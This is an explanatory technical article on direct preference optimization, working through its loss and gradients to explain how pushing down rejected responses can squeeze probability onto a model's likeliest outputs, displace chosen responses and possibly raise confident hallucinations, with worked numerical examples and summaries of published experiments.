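# Overfitting to chosen and rejected responses in preference training, and how it can cause hallucination

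## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and hallucination

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers take two answers to the same prompt, mark one as better, and adjust the model to favour it. Many now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO trains the model directly on these pairs, without a separate scoring model or reinforcement learning.

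DPO minimises a loss that depends only on how far apart the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers move. The loss can therefore fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Any probability the two answers lose goes to other outputs, some of which may be false. Language models already produce false or unsupported statements, called hallucinations. Whether and how preference training adds to them depends on how the models assign probability.

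### Probability, token by token

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) describe this computation in two parts. A neural network turns the text so far into a vector, and a matrix with one row per token turns that vector into logits. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. For example, if the prompt is "The sky is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "blue" with logit 5, "grey" with 3 and "green" with 2, the exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 7.4, and the probabilities are about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Probabilities always sum to 1, so changing one token's logit also changes the probabilities of the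 others.

The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly with length, so a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Researchers therefore use its natural logarithm, called the log-probability, which is about −69 here. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a drop of 1 means the response is about 2.7 times less likely. A log-probability is at most 0 and has no lower limit.

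Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) optimises this number directly. The developer collects prompts with good responses and minimises the negative log-probability of those responses, summed over their tokens. For a single token, the gradient of this loss with respect to the logits is the list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct token. A training step towards "blue" therefore raises its logit in proportion to 1 − 0.844 = 0.156, and lowers those of "grey" and "green" in proportion to 0.114 and 0.042. These changes shrink as the model assigns more probability to the correct token. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) found that the average log-probability of the training responses rose from about −130 to about −90 during SFT, which gives a sense of scale for the numbers below.

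### Preference pairs and where they come from

SFT uses only good examples, whereas a preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a worse, rejected response. Papers also call the responses preferred and dispreferred, or positive and negative. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for a common implementation, gives a minimal example with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen response "blue" and the rejected response "green". Real pairs are much longer, and the two responses usually differ in many ways. Some developers design pairs specifically to reduce hallucination. For example, *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) deals with models that misuse software tools. When a prompt requires a tool that is missing, its chosen response is an honest abstention.

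A person or another model labels which of two responses is better. The label records only this comparison, so a mediocre or wrong response can be chosen if the alternative looked worse.

The source of the two responses matters a good deal. Pairs are on-policy when the model in training produced both responses and a rater then compared them. They are off-policy when the responses came from people, another model, or an old dataset. Ren and Sutherland point out that the model probably assigns little probability to off-policy responses, both chosen and rejected, whereas responses sampled from the model are fairly likely under it. Lowering the probability of an already unlikely response can shift probability to the model's most likely output, which is called the squeezing effect.

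The line between on-policy and off-policy pairs is not sharp. Rafailov and colleagues' standard recipe samples both responses from the model before preference training, so the pairs start out on-policy and become less so as the model changes, unless the developer keeps drawing new ones. *P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser test. It counts a response as on-policy if the starting model gives it more than some small probability, so even a sentence written by a person can qualify. The paper's own pairs, for models that answer questions about images, come from the starting model, but that model wrote some of the responses after seeing cropped, partly erased or noisy versions of the image. Those responses are not strictly on-policy for the original image. Comparing "on-policy" results across papers therefore requires checking which definition each paper uses.

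### The DPO loss and its gradient

Rafailov and colleagues start from the older procedure, in which a reward model scores responses and reinforcement learning raises the score, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They show that the best model under that objective carries its own reward. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response equals a constant β (beta) times the log of a ratio: its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, turns the difference between two rewards into the chance that a rater prefers the first response. The prompt term cancels in that difference. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the pair. For one pair it reads:

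Δ⁺ = log π(y⁺ | x) − log π_ref(y⁺ | x)

Δ⁻ = log π(y⁻ | x) − log π_ref(y⁻ | x)

m = β (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)

loss = −log σ(m)

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the model being trained, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of it from before preference training, usually the product of SFT. Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are the changes in the log-probabilities of y⁺ and y⁻ since preference training began. m is the reward margin, and the sigmoid, σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

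The margin is the log-probability gap multiplied by the constant β. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for one summarisation task. A margin of 4 requires a gap of 40 units of log-probability when β is 0.1, but only 8 when β is 0.5. A small β therefore lets the model move much further from its starting point before the loss flattens out.

For the gradient, write a for σ(m), so that the loss is −log a, and apply the chain rule. The derivative of −log a with respect to a is −1/a. The derivative of a with respect to m is a(1 − a). The derivative of m with respect to the model's parameters is β[∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x)], since the reference model is frozen and its terms drop out. Multiplying the three gives:

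∇loss = −β(1 − a) [∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x)]

Because training moves against the gradient, each step is an SFT step on the chosen response and a reversed SFT step on the rejected one, both scaled by β(1 − a). With β = 0.1, this factor starts at 0.05, because the margin is 0 and a is 0.5, and shrinks as the margin grows. The shrinking helps keep the model from degenerating. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version without the weight, which raised the chosen response's log-probability and lowered the rejected one's, and on summarisation the model ended up repeating the word "when".

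The same factor scales the pushes on chosen and rejected tokens, but the pushes can still differ in size. The upward push on a chosen token weakens as the token becomes likely, while the downward push on a rejected token, before scaling by this factor, strengthens as the token becomes unlikely.

Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen response loses 10 units of log-probability and the rejected response loses 50. The margin is 0.1 × (−10 + 50) = 4, and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.018, even though the chosen response is now about 22,000 times less likely than before. The loss would be the same if the chosen response had gained 20 units and the rejected one had lost 20.

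| Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Margin | Loss | Chosen response compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | unchanged |
| +20 | −20 | 4 | 0.018 | about 485 million times likelier |
| 0 | −40 | 4 | 0.018 | unchanged |
| −10 | −50 | 4 | 0.018 | about 22,000 times less likely |

The reference model doesn't prevent the outcome in the last row. It only provides the baseline for measuring changes, so if the log-probabilities of both responses fall by the same amount, the margin doesn't change. The drift penalty in the older objective covered everything the model might generate, while the DPO loss for a pair contains the probabilities of just two responses. Razin and colleagues make the same observation about the loss. They use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the chosen response becomes less likely while the loss improves.

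### What overfitting means here

Overfitting usually means that a model fits its training examples in ways that do not carry over to new cases. In preference training, the word refers to two different things.

DPO can lower its loss by widening the margin m between chosen and rejected responses. According to Hugging Face's manual, this typically happens in practice by making rejected responses less likely, rather than by making chosen ones likelier. The loss, −log σ(m), keeps falling however large m gets, so a pair with a single label has no margin at which training is finished. If ten raters labeled the pair and eight preferred the chosen response, the average loss would be lowest at a margin of ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, and a larger margin would raise it. With only one label, the gradient shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the margin. *Towards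 a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists easy overfitting to the pairwise labels among DPO's known weaknesses. Easy pairs add to the problem in training on images and text, according to *DA-DPO* (2026), which attributes overfitting there to an imbalance in the data and gives harder pairs more weight.

A model can also overfit to the particular wording or facts of the chosen responses. Training that pushes up a chosen response raises the probability of that exact sequence, including its names, dates and phrasing, and some of the increase carries over to other prompts. Ren and Sutherland found that SFT on many question-answer pairs also raised the probability of giving one question's answer to a different question. They offer this as a possible explanation of some hallucinations, in which a model uses a fact from an unrelated training example.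 For DPO, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, held one side of the pairs fixed and varied the quality of the other. Better chosen responses consistently improved the trained model, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. Errors in chosen responses are therefore likely to do more harm than poorly picked rejected responses.

The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one form can worsen the other. Adding a loss term that keeps the probability of chosen responses high works against suppression, but it also trains the model more on the exact content of those responses.

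### Kinds of hallucination

In the broad sense that suits this literature, a hallucination is output that presents as fact something false or something its source text or image does not support. Falsehood and lack of support need separate tests. In an example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and the user asks where the document says they took place. A model that answers "Paris" is right about the world but unfaithful to the document. A model can also faithfully repeat an error in its source. With images, the problem is usually lack of support. Zhang and colleagues, for example, describe hallucination as text without faithful grounding in the visual input.

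Researchers define hallucination differently, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition determines what a benchmark measures. Bang and colleagues define it more narrowly than the broad sense of the term, as output that contradicts or lacks support in either the prompt or the training data. By their definition, a model that describes a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop has hallucinated. A model whose training data end in September 2023, and which names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games, has not hallucinated, although its answer is out of date and wrong.

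Confident errors can occur in any of these categories. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a wrong answer as confident when the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.95. Because this is a per-token average, the probability of the whole answer can be far lower. A 100-token answer with every token at 0.95 has a probability of about 0.006. The measure also doesn't depend on whether the wording sounds sure. The paper puts these errors in a separate category because a system that declines to answer below some threshold can catch an error at 0.3 to 0.5 but misses one at 0.95.

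A model's confident errors can increase much more than its total errors. By Huang and colleagues' counts, the base version of Mistral-7B answered 10,622 of 22,267 factual questions wrongly, and the version tuned to follow instructions answered 12,971 wrongly, a rise of about a fifth. Confident errors rose from 97 to 1,366, about fourteenfold. The comparison includes everything done to the model after its initial training, so it cannot by itself show that DPO caused the increase.

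The DPO loss has no term for truth, so truth affects training only through the preference labels, and judges can miss errors. In one sample from Rafailov and colleagues, a user asked for help with an essay on the American civil rights movement. Their DPO-trained model answered at length and falsely described African Americans as "then the dominant racial and ethnic group in the United States". The dataset's chosen response had only asked what the user wanted to write about. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the DPO model's answer for its detail. One sample from a small early model can't show how often this happens, but a developer who built new preference pairs from that verdict would train on the false sentence as part of a chosen response.

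## Where probability goes when a rejected response is pushed down

When training makes a rejected response less likely, the probability it loses must go to other outputs. In the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland identified, the most likely output gains probability, while almost every other output loses it along with the rejected response. The chosen response therefore does not necessarily gain.

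### The update for a single token

Ren and Sutherland start with the prediction of one token. They hold fixed the vector that the network computes from the text so far, and let training change only the matrix that turns this vector into logits. That reduces the problem to multi-class logistic regression, a standard statistical model that they can analyse exactly. If y is the rejected token, a step that pushes it down changes the logits as follows:

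new logit of y = old logit − s(1 − p_y)

new logit of any other token i = old logit + s·p_i

Here p_y and p_i are the tokens' probabilities before the step, and the step size s is the learning rate times the squared length of the fixed vector. An SFT step on y would make the same changes with opposite signs.

The rejected token's logit falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to its token's current probability, so a token with probability 0.70 gets 70 times the increase of a token with probability 0.01. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends this work, explains that the softmax divides by a total over all tokens, so increasing that total also lowers the rejected token's probability. A small addition to the largest logit increases the total most because the exponential function is steepest there.

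Whatever the starting distribution, the rejected token always loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens always gains. Ren and Sutherland also say that the lost probability goes largely to that token, but they prove only that its probability rises. They show that in a uniform distribution, the lost probability spreads evenly over all the other tokens.

They add three trends, which they describe as general tendencies:

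- Likely tokens tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose.
- A more peaked distribution squeezes harder, until only the top token gains.
- The less likely the rejected token was, the more the remaining tokens lose to the top one.

For a very small step, all three follow from one expression. The log-probability of a token i other than y changes by s(p_i + p_y − Q), where Q is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. Q is close to 1 when one token dominates and close to 0 when many tokens share the probability. A token gains only if p_i + p_y exceeds Q, which is harder when the distribution is more peaked or the rejected token is less likely.

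Ren and Sutherland also ran the step on simulated distributions over 50 classes. When every class had a probability of about 0.02, the probability removed from one class spread evenly over the others. In a distribution with a few likely classes, pushing down the most likely one moved its probability to three other likely classes and left the rest almost unchanged. Pushing down a class with a probability of about 0.00001 in that distribution greatly raised the probability of the most likely class and lowered all the others, including the three that had gained before.

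### A worked example

Suppose a question has four possible one-token answers. A false answer has probability 0.70, the true answer 0.20, a third answer 0.09 and the rejected answer 0.01. One step of size 1 against the rejected answer raises the false answer's logit by 0.70 and the true answer's by 0.20. The table shows the resulting probabilities and two variations.

| | False | True | Third | Rejected |
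|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely rejected answer, before | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| After the downward push | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| After the downward push and an equal upward push on the true answer | 0.523 | 0.407 | 0.067 | 0.003 |
| Likely rejected answer, before | 0.500 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.300 |
| After the downward push | 0.687 | 0.145 | 0.044 | 0.124 |

In the first case, the false answer's probability rises by 0.103. Most of that, 0.061, comes from the true answer, although the training step targeted neither of them. Another 0.034 comes from the third answer, and only 0.008 comes from the rejected answer, whose probability was just 0.01 to begin with.

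When the rejected answer starts at 0.30, the same step lowers its probability, as a developer would want. The false answer gains 0.187, but 0.176 of this comes from the rejected answer, and the true answer loses only 0.005. With a step a tenth of the size, the true answer would gain slightly, ending at 0.151. The table shows a small loss because the rejected answer becomes unlikely and the false one becomes dominant during the larger step.

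The two cases correspond roughly to off-policy and on-policy pairs, but a pair can move from one to the other during training as its rejected response becomes less and less likely. According to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), pushing rejected responses down is a normal part of preference learning, and the harm begins when training keeps pushing down a response that is already very unlikely. The paper also reproduces the redistribution in logistic regression, so the effect doesn't depend on DPO or on language models.

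Real training takes many steps, each far smaller than 1. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses how they add up. It focuses on the residual, the gap between the predicted probabilities and the target. Steps against the rejected response make the residual grow, fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. The paper uses "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" interchangeably. Separating them is more useful, because squeezing concerns which output gains probability and displacement concerns whether the chosen response loses it. If the chosen response is already the model's most likely output, squeezing can make it even more likely.

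### Why the upward push does not cancel the squeeze

Each DPO step also pushes the chosen response up, with the same weight. Suppose the true answer in the example is the chosen one. The upward push raises its logit by 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 and lowers every other logit in proportion to its answer's probability. For the two answers that are neither chosen nor rejected, this reduction exactly cancels the increase from the downward push, so their logits don't change. In total, the true answer's logit rises by 1 and the rejected answer's falls by 1. The true answer's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.407, and the false answer's drops to 0.523 even though its logit is unchanged.

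If the pushes cancel, DPO shouldn't squeeze at all, which is an objection to the whole account. Razin and colleagues make this point about the one-step analysis, and Ren accepts it when both pushes act on the same context, meaning the prompt plus all the tokens before the one being predicted. In full responses, the pushes soon act on different contexts.

In Ren's example, the chosen response begins "I think" and the rejected one begins "I don't believe". At the first token, both responses have the same context and the same token, so the pushes cancel completely. At the second, the context is still the same, so, as in the worked example, "think" becomes more likely, "don't" becomes less likely and there is no squeezing. From the third token on, the upward push acts after "I think" and the downward push after "I don't". The downward push now squeezes probability towards the most likely continuation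 of "I don't", and the upward push offsets this only partly because it acts in a different context. The offset shrinks as the two texts diverge, so a long response can contain hundreds of positions with little cancellation.

Ren tested this with a 2-gram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it. The vocabulary had 16 tokens, each with a fixed random vector. Ren drew a positive and a negative sequence of equal length uniformly at random from these tokens, so neither contained any pattern to learn. Training on the positive sequence alone made the predictions flatter. Training on both, with equally strong pushes up and down, made them noticeably more peaked, though the top token sometimes changed during training.

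The thesis sums this up as "Positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite." A prompt such as "My favourite video game is" has many acceptable continuations. Upward pushes from different examples raise the probability of different continuations, which builds a plateau. Downward pushes also land on different tokens, but they all move probability towards the same dominant token, so their side effects add up. The experiment shows that paired upward and downward pushes can fail to cancel even when they are equal in number and strength. It does not measure how large the remaining effect is in a language model, where chosen and rejected responses follow patterns and the network's vectors change during training.

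*SPS* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, extends the argument from tokens to whole responses by treating all candidate sequences as options in a single distribution. On that view, pushing down an unlikely sequence concentrates probability on the most likely one. This picture is useful but idealised, because a language model has no separate logit for each complete response. Training can change a response's probability only by changing the model's token predictions, many of which are shared with other responses.

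### Experiments on Pythia and Qwen1.5

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in two families of small open models, Pythia (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (0.5 and 1.8 billion). They randomly sampled 5,000 training examples from each of two public preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. The responses came with the datasets, so the DPO training was off-policy.

Nobody can track every possible response to a prompt, so they built a probe set. It took 500 of the training prompts and followed 14 kinds of response to each, recording the average log-probability of each kind as training went on:

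- the model's own answer from before fine-tuning
- the chosen response and three rephrasings of it, one by the model and two by ChatGPT, of which one kept the meaning and the other the format
- the rejected response and three rephrasings made in the same way
- a chosen response to a different training question, and one to a question from the test set
- an unrelated English sentence
- the words of the chosen response in random order, and the words of an unrelated sentence in random order

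The rephrasings are used to test whether changing the probability of one response also changes the probability of similar ones. The unrelated and scrambled texts have little or nothing in common with either response, so a fall in their probability suggests that training affects the whole distribution.

As expected from the direct updates, the rejected response lost probability faster than its rephrasings, the chosen response lost it more slowly than its rephrasings, and rephrasings of chosen responses lost it more slowly than rephrasings of rejected ones. The gap between the chosen and rejected responses widened throughout. But the chosen response still became less likely, after an early rise in some runs, and so did the other kinds of response in the probe set, including scrambled words. At the same learning rate, most kinds of response lost probability much faster under DPO than under SFT.

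To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland built another sequence from the model's most probable token at each position, given the prompt and the chosen response up to that point. The total log-probability of these tokens rose by 50 in eight passes through the data, from −113 to −63. The chosen response gained only about 40 during SFT.

The sequence of likeliest tokens is used only for measurement, and the model would not write it. The model predicts each token from the preceding words of the chosen response rather than from the other tokens in the sequence, so together they may not form a sentence. The measurement shows that the model's predictions became much more peaked at those positions. In the thesis, Ren repeated the measurement with random words in place of the chosen response and again found a steady rise, so the peaking was not limited to texts like those in the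 pairs.

Ren and Sutherland also ran DPO after 0, 1 and 10 passes of SFT on the chosen responses. Longer SFT made the probabilities of the probe responses fall faster once DPO began. This fits the squeezing explanation, because longer SFT leaves the distribution more peaked and the rejected response less likely. As a remedy, they tried including the rejected responses in the SFT stage, which slowed the rise of the most likely tokens. Together, these interventions are better evidence that squeezing is the cause than the curves alone. Some doubt remains about scale, because the models were small and DPO ran for eight passes, whereas developers typically run it for one.

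Ren uses the same results to explain why the probability of a chosen response often rises at first and falls later. The upward push on a chosen response is strong but mainly affects that response. Pushing down the rejected response in the same pair also lowers the chosen one somewhat, because the two share a prompt. Training pushes down the rejected responses in all the other pairs too, and each of these pushes has a tiny effect on this chosen response. But in a dataset of 5,000 pairs there are 4,999 of them, and they become more harmful as the rejected responses become less likely. In Ren's account, their combined effect eventually outweighs the upward push. This is an interpretation of the curves, and other mechanisms could contribute to the fall.

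### The rival account: dispersal to unseen responses

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe the destination differently. They argue that probability disperses at random to responses outside the preference data.

Their argument starts from the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses, π⁺ for the chosen and π⁻ for the rejected. The derivative for the rejected response is π⁺/π⁻ times as large as the one for the chosen response. If the chosen response has probability 0.20 and the rejected one 0.01, it is 20 times as large. As π⁻ approaches zero, the derivative for the rejected response grows without limit and the one for the chosen response approaches zero, so DPO does little except suppress rejected responses. The probability of the chosen response tends to fall as well, because the two responses often share tokens and patterns.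 The probability taken from both must go to other responses.

The unlimited growth comes from taking the derivative with respect to probability. Training adjusts logits through the model's parameters, and changing the logit of an unlikely token barely changes its probability, which cancels the growth. Yan and colleagues also find in their appendix that, for single tokens, the pushes from the chosen and rejected responses are of similar size. They maintain that the imbalance still matters over whole sequences, but the derivatives alone don't prove that DPO's steps become unstable.

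A toy model illustrates the dispersal. It is a small neural network that chooses among 10 responses to each of 4 prompts. Four of the responses are chosen, four are rejected, and two never appear in the preference data. In the main run, the eight responses in the data each start with a probability of 0.12. At first, the chosen responses gain probability and the rejected ones lose it. Later, the chosen responses lose probability too, and the two unseen responses gain it.

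The size of the effect depended on the starting probabilities. When all eight responses started at 0.12, the best response peaked at about 0.6 and little probability went to the unseen ones. Yan and colleagues imitated off-policy data by starting the chosen responses, the rejected responses or both at 0.02, and all the problems became worse. But because probabilities sum to 1, starting all eight at 0.02 leaves 0.84 for the two unseen responses, which makes them the most likely outputs from the beginning. If only the chosen or only the rejected responses start at 0.02, the unseen ones share 0.44 and are still the most likely. So the settings with strong "dispersal" are ones in which squeezing would also send probability to the unseen responses.

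The two accounts therefore conflict less than their names suggest, because "unseen" means absent from the preference pairs, and with off-policy data the model's most likely answer is usually absent from them. Probabilities sum to one, so the unseen responses as a group gain whatever the chosen and rejected responses lose overall. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that probability moves to responses outside the data if the expected changes in the chosen and rejected probabilities add up to less than zero. This sum gives the amount that moves, but not which of the many other responses receives it.

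The accounts differ on where the lost probability goes, and which one is right depends on the shape of the distribution. The probability spreads evenly when the distribution is nearly flat, as in Ren and Sutherland's uniform case, and concentrates on the top output when the distribution is peaked and the rejected response is unlikely. Language models usually give most of the probability to a few of their tens of thousands of tokens, so the second case should be the common one for off-policy pairs. The probe set also suggests this. If the probability had dispersed randomly, unrelated sentences should have become more likely or at least held steady, but they became less likely while the likeliest tokens gained probability. Some predictions are flatter, for instance where many next words would do equally well, and there the lost probability can spread more widely.

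Yan and colleagues also tested larger models, Baichuan2 with 13 and 33 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. For on-policy pairs, the 33-billion model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. The 13-billion model trained on the same pairs, which were only approximately on-policy for it. For off-policy pairs, the chosen response was the dataset's own solution, and the rejected one came from an older Qwen model. The table shows the share of answers that received full marks from GPT-4 for both the result and the reasoning.

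| Source of the pairs | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Both on-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Chosen off-policy, rejected on-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Chosen on-policy, rejected off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Both off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The smaller model's results varied with the source of the rejected response. It did worse than with no DPO in both settings where the rejected responses were off-policy, as either account would predict. The larger model fits this pattern less well, because fully off-policy pairs gave its second-best score. On-policy pairs gave both models their best score, and the rejected responses' log-probability fell most slowly with those pairs. These scores measure mathematical performance, so they can't be used to determine which outputs received the lost probability.

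### From squeezing to false content

None of these experiments measured whether squeezing makes a model state more falsehoods. Ren and Sutherland link it to two other problems, repetition and bias from earlier training. As predictions become more peaked, a model more easily gets stuck on a phrase. The thesis includes one reply that repeatedly thanks the user for "using me" and another with a long string of questions beginning "What if it makes you". Squeezing can also reinforce bias from earlier training because it strengthens whatever outputs were already likely, whether or not anyone would prefer them. Their explanation of hallucination, that answers carry over from other questions, concerns SFT rather than squeezing.

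The link to false content is an inference, and it depends on whether the likeliest output is false. In the worked example, the likeliest output was a false answer at 0.70. Four downward steps of size 1 on the rejected answer, without any upward push, would raise the false answer's probability to 0.979 and cut the true answer's from 0.20 to 0.016. That would turn an ordinary error into a confident one by Huang and colleagues' threshold of 0.95. If the answer at 0.70 had been true, the same four steps would have made the model more likely to answer correctly.

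## Why the chosen response can lose probability too

The chosen response often becomes less likely during DPO, even though every step pushes its probability up. Squeezing may explain part of this in long responses, but Razin and colleagues found that it can also happen when both responses are single tokens and share the same context. They attribute this to the model representing the two responses in nearly the same way. The upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one then mostly cancel, and what remains can favour some other answer over the chosen one.

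### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Razin and colleagues formally define likelihood displacement as occurring when training lowers the average log-probability of a dataset's chosen responses even though it also lowers the loss. They apply the same comparison to single pairs, so many pairs can show displacement even when the dataset's average rises.

Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen response, as when "Paris" loses probability to "It is Paris", but catastrophic if they are much worse, as when "Paris" loses probability to "Lyon". The chosen response's log-probability curve can look the same in both cases.

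### One prompt and one token

To find the simplest setting that produces displacement, Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt at a time, with one-token responses. The prompts came from Persona, a dataset in which the model says whether it would make a given statement. They first ran SFT on 1,000 prompts about whether the ends justify the means. Each label was chosen at random from words like "No", "Never" and "Maybe" for statements that fit the view that they do, and from words like "Yes" and "Sure" for the rest. They then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt and response pair, repeating this for ten prompts per setting and discarding runs in which the loss rose at any step.

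| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Largest fall in chosen token | Notable gains, similar meaning | Notable gains, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of "yes" | none |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | variants of "no" | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | variants of "yes" | none |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
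| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "yes" | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The chosen token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When the pair was "Yes" and "No", that probability went to the chosen word in lower case or with a leading space, which makes no difference to a user. Words with a different meaning gained probability only when the chosen and rejected tokens were close in meaning.

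Each of these falls is the largest drop between any two steps, so it makes the change from start to finish look bigger than it was. After five steps, the chosen token was among the three tokens that had gained the most probability in 46 of the 51 runs that Razin and colleagues kept. After 100 steps, it was still among the top three in 34. Most of these runs therefore don't count as displacement under the start-to-finish definition. The rise of "Yes" was also brief. In OLMo-1B, training to prefer "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" in all eight runs, by an average of 0.40 after five steps. By step 25, "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90, and "Yes" was no longer among the tokens that had gained the most.

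The experiment narrows down the causes. The falls also appeared in models that had skipped SFT, where they ranged from 0.10 to 0.99, so they don't depend on the SFT stage before DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues (2024) had pointed to. Nor do they depend on limited model capacity or the presence of many training examples, which Tajwar and colleagues (2024) had blamed, because the experiment used one prompt and a model with 8 billion parameters has ample capacity for that. Pal and colleagues (2024) had blamed pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few edits turn one response into the other, but turning "Sure" into "Yes" takes four single-letter edits, as many as "Sure" has letters.

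So none of the proposed causes is necessary for displacement, though any of them could make it worse. Edit distance also predicted displacement poorly on ordinary data. Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance and trained on subsets of 512. The chosen responses' average log-probability rose for almost every subset, whether or not the two responses in each pair were similar.

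### The direction of the update

Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. For training on one pair in very small steps, the chain rule gives:

rate of change of log π(y⁺ | x) = β(1 − a)(g⁺·g⁺ − g⁺·g⁻)

The factor β(1 − a) is the usual DPO weight. The product g⁺·g⁺ measures how much pushing the chosen response up raises its probability, and it is never negative. The product g⁺·g⁻ measures how much pushing the rejected response down also lowers the chosen one. It is large when the two responses depend on the same parameters in the same way, and if it exceeds g⁺·g⁺, the chosen response loses probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* notes that Yuan and colleagues (2024) call this kind of coupling "gradient entanglement".

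Razin and colleagues work out the formula for single tokens. They treat the hidden vector h, which the network computes from the prompt, as if training could change it freely, together with the output matrix. This ignores the network's architecture but keeps the mathematics tractable. Write w_z for the row of the output matrix that belongs to token z, so that the token's logit is w_z·h. Let w⁺ and w⁻ be the rows of the chosen and rejected tokens, p⁺ and p⁻ their probabilities, and w̄ the average of all rows, weighted by probability. Their first theorem can then be written as:

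rate of change of log π(y⁺ | x) = β(1 − a)[(w⁺ − w̄)·(w⁺ − w⁻) + (1 − p⁺ + p⁻)|h|²]

The part with |h|² comes from training the output matrix and is never negative. If the hidden vector h stays fixed, as in Ren and Sutherland's one-token analysis, only this part remains, so the chosen token cannot lose probability. For single tokens, displacement therefore requires h to change.

DPO moves h in the direction w⁺ − w⁻. This raises the logit of every token whose row points that way, and the chosen token loses out if the average row lies far enough along that direction. Multiplying out the first product gives the two quantities that can drag the chosen token down:

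- (1 − p⁺ + p⁻) w⁺·w⁻, which grows with the similarity of the chosen and rejected tokens' rows
- the sum of p_z w_z·(w⁺ − w⁻) over all other tokens z, which is the pull of those tokens along the difference

A second theorem identifies which of the other tokens gain. For any token z outside the pair:

rate of change of log π(z | x) = β(1 − a)[w_z·(w⁺ − w⁻) + c]

The term c is the same for every such token, so the tokens whose rows align best with w⁺ − w⁻ gain the most log-probability, regardless of their meaning or current probability. In the squeezing effect, by contrast, a token's current probability determines whether it gains.

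### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model has only three tokens and its vectors have two coordinates. The first coordinate stands for negative answers and the second for common one-word replies. The rows are (4, 2) for "No", (4, 0) for "Never" and (0, 4) for "Yes", and the hidden vector is (0.3, 0.4). The logits are then 2.0 for "No", 1.2 for "Never" and 1.6 for "Yes".

If "No" is the chosen token and "Never" the rejected one, the difference between their rows in the output matrix is (0, 2). The first coordinate, which makes them negative answers, is 4 for both tokens and cancels out. DPO therefore moves the hidden vector only along the second coordinate, where "Yes" has a larger value than "No". The table shows what happens as the second coordinate of the hidden vector grows in steps of 0.2, with the output matrix held fixed.

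| Hidden vector | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.472 | 0.212 | 0.316 |
| (0.3, 0.6) | 0.435 | 0.131 | 0.435 |
| (0.3, 0.8) | 0.371 | 0.075 | 0.554 |
| (0.3, 1.0) | 0.298 | 0.040 | 0.662 |

The log-probability gap between "No" and "Never" widens by 0.4 at every step, so the DPO loss keeps improving while the model comes to favour "Yes". Training the output matrix at the same step size reduces the drop in the probability of "No" but doesn't prevent it. After the first step, the probability is 0.445 instead of 0.435.

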